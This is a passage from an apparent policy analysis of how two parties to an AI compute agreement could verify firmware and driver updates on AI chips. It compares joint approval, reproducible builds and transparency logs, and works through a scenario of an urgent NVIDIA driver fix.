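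Monitoring from outside the chips could avoid part of this problem. If B watches the traffic between A's servers with a separate device, only the device's software has to stay fixed, and A can patch its drivers without asking B. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar case for putting the security processor on the data path, where it can treat the AI chip as a black box. But someone then has to work out from the traffic what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues say that using such data to verify that a cluster ran only the program its owner declared is an unsolved problem.

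### Requiring joint approval

Under joint approval, a new release counts only after all the parties have signed it. Aarne and Petrie's basic design works like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in each device. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs.
2. The device installs new firmware only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each release expires after a set time, such as three months. A device that has no newer release by then locks down.
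4. If the approvers can't agree on a new release, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

No party can introduce a change by itself, and the expiry date retires old versions even if everyone forgets them. But any approver can block a release, and adding approvers makes agreement slower. The original FlexHEG plan would have limited what future rules could contain, which might have made approval less contentious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of that plan are probably infeasible in early versions.

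The extensions in step 4 are meant to prevent blackmail. Without them, an approver that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign anything. But extensions allow another kind of cheating. After all the approvers sign a stricter release, a few of them could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in a hidden data centre, where the chips can't detect that a newer release exists.

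Attestation would reveal the old version on any chip that reports, but the cheating party could claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a tamper-protected device that numbers every signature, so nobody can secretly sign two conflicting releases. They leave the details to later research.

Voting would weaken the veto. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes code for firmware that accepts an update with valid signatures from *k* of *n* parties, so blocking a release takes *n* − *k* + 1 parties. If A and B add a neutral third party and require two signatures, neither A nor B can block a release alone, and either can be made to accept a release that the other two parties sign. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. *Technical Options* also describes a graduated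 rule, in which replacing the whole system takes a supermajority and changing a setting within an agreed range takes fewer signatures.

### Rebuilding the software independently

With a reproducible build, B can compute the hash itself, so it has to trust only the compiler and source code that it can read, not the publisher's binary. This works especially well for small patches, because reviewers can focus on the lines that changed.

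Much of an AI server's software can't be checked by rebuilding it from source. Wilde and colleagues found that builds are seldom reproducible, and outsiders can't rebuild NVIDIA's GPU firmware because its source is closed. B can confirm that A runs the same firmware as everyone else but can't check that firmware against source code.

*Move fast, make shit* suggests that a cloud provider would show the code of its host systems only to a government that spends billions and signs a confidentiality agreement. That could let one of two rival states inspect the code while the other has to rely on its rival's inspection. An attestable build could certify that a release was built from particular secret source code, but only if B trusts the maker of the hardware that signs the certificate.

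The engineer considers the choice of compiler the hardest part. Google builds its virtual firmware with its own up-to-date compiler. A customer who prefers Debian's compiler would get a much older one and might run into problems already fixed in Google's.

Embargoes can also make urgent fixes hard to review. Companies that receive early warning of a vulnerability often have to agree not to publish the fix or its details until a set date. Until then, B may have the new binary but not be allowed to see the source, at a time when it most needs to review the fix quickly.

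### Recording every release in a public log

A transparency log is a list that publishers can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries from without detection. If verifiers accept only releases in the log, a publisher can still sign a malicious build but can't use it on a few servers in secret. Unmitigated Risk proposes a log of reference values modelled on Certificate Transparency, the public record that made wrongly issued website certificates visible. Google already publishes a log for the factory images of its Pixel phones. As of April 2026, server firmware makers had not adopted the approach.

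Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A release reaches users as follows:

1. Apple signs the release and enters its measurements in the log.
2. A PCC server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's phone encrypts its request so that only servers running listed software can read it. The blogger Willison (2024) highlights Apple's description of this as an "enforceable guarantee".
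4. Apple publishes the software image within 90 days of the log entry, or once a relevant update is available, if that is sooner. These terms are in Apple's 2024 announcement, which a user reposted on ComputerBase.
5. Researchers check the image against the log and examine it. According to Techstrong IT, they can start each release in a virtual environment and run demonstration models on it. Apple has released source code only for some components, under a limited-use licence.

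Apple's original announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, also ruled out loading extra software on a running server to give Apple staff more access. This matters for the log because researchers learn little from a published image if the operator can add to it later.

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In 2026, Apple extended it to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, which are much closer to the machines an AI agreement would cover. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple will again publish all binaries, and its transparency rules cover the whole software stack, from firmware through the host's operating system to the application. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. Attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised.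 Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

The Google engineer wrote in 2025 that no cloud provider would publish its infrastructure for competitors to copy. Apple's plan suggests that a large enough customer can get at least the binaries. But binaries take much longer to examine than source code, and publishing NVIDIA's firmware doesn't let anyone rebuild it.

PCC also does not solve the approval problem. Apple says its devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so outsiders can use the log to check Apple's choices but have no say in them. Phone users have mostly accepted this by buying the phone. B has not agreed to let A's supplier decide, and the 90-day limit would make B wait too long to see the image. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a forbidden training run could be well under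 way by then.

A log lets B discover a bad release but doesn't stop A from running it. The Google engineer recommends posting signed binaries at least two weeks before using them, so that researchers can compare them with the previous version. That wait would give B time to object before A runs the release, but it would also hold up fixes for known security holes.

Someone also has to read what the publishers post. Suppose B has one audit team that needs four weeks per release. It can complete 13 audits a year, enough for the eight driver updates on NVIDIA's R580 branch. If it also has to audit NVIDIA's 12 monthly PyTorch containers, it will be seven releases behind by the end of the year. Comparing each version with the last would save time, but a new PyTorch release can change a lot of code. An unread log entry still records which software A ran, so B could check it after an incident, but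 it gives B no assurance in the meantime.

### An urgent driver fix

Suppose A and B both use NVIDIA servers and have approved the same driver. Monitoring software in the guest system records each training run. On day 0, NVIDIA releases a fix for a flaw that lets any program in the VM take over the guest kernel. A thief could use the flaw to steal A's model weights, and A could use it to falsify its own monitoring records.

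The table assumes that A wants the fix and B has approved only the old version. Attackers learn how to exploit the flaw by day 7 by comparing the two versions. B's auditors need 21 days to examine the new driver as a binary, or 3 days if they can read the changed source and rebuild it.

| Rule | When A can install the fix | Who is exposed | What a party could do by delaying or refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
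| Vendor's signature | Day 0 | B, if the release hides something | A could keep the old driver on some servers and use the flaw to cheat |
| Frozen version | After renegotiation | Both, to thieves from day 7 and to each other's cheating | Either could demand concessions before reopening the agreement |
| Joint approval | Day 21 | Both, to thieves from day 7 to day 21 | B could keep A on the flawed driver |
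| Reproducible build, then approval | Day 3 with the source; day 21 without it | Nobody to thieves who learn from the fix, if B has the source | Whoever controls the source could withhold it |
| Transparency log | Day 0 | B, until its audit ends on day 21 | B can't hold up the fix; A could run a bad release for 21 days, but would leave evidence |

The vendor's signature and the log both let A patch immediately, but B bears the risk that a release is malicious. B might never find out if it has only the signature. The log would let B prove it on day 21, but by then A might have done three weeks of forbidden training. No penalty can undo that training, so the log protects B only if the consequences of discovery deter A.

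Approving the fix doesn't make A install it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could delay installing an update until the others had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. B therefore has to set a date after which it rejects the old driver. FlexHEG hardware could enforce the date with operating licences that specify a minimum version. But if licences last three months, A could renew just before that date and keep using the flawed driver for nearly three months after it.

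Joint approval gives B the most power to do harm. As long as B runs the same driver, it is exposed too and has reason to approve the fix quickly. But if B uses different chips, or has quietly blocked the flaw on its own servers, it loses nothing by waiting and could use the time to attack A's servers. A cannot tell a slow audit from a deliberate delay. Extending the old release's life works well enough in a political disagreement, but here it would only keep the flawed driver running. If that release expires on day 30 and B will sign neither an extension nor the fix, A's servers lock down.

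A refusal to approve a release does less damage if the hardware only reports what it runs and doesn't enforce the rules. *Technical Options* treats voluntary updates as sufficient in that case, because the hardware's report shows which version is present. A could install the fix on day 0, report the new hash and explain why. B could then ask about the unapproved driver while A's data centre kept working. For ambiguous findings like this, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, which can escalate to a focused investigation or a temporary pause. Reporting without enforcement seems better for two parties that both expect emergencies, although it relies on B to react when A's explanation is false.

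An agreement could also let A run an urgent fix provisionally while B audits it, provided the fix is logged and vendor-signed. A could abuse this by calling every update urgent. With eight driver updates a year and 21 days for each audit, A would spend 168 days, or 46% of the year, on drivers B had not yet approved. The agreement would need to limit how often A can do this or give B other checks during each audit. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms, so B might send inspectors to A's data centres until the audit ends.

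If B finds a problem on day 21, A can't safely go back to the old driver, because it still has the original flaw and rollback protection may block it. A would need a third version from NVIDIA, and B would have to audit that one too.
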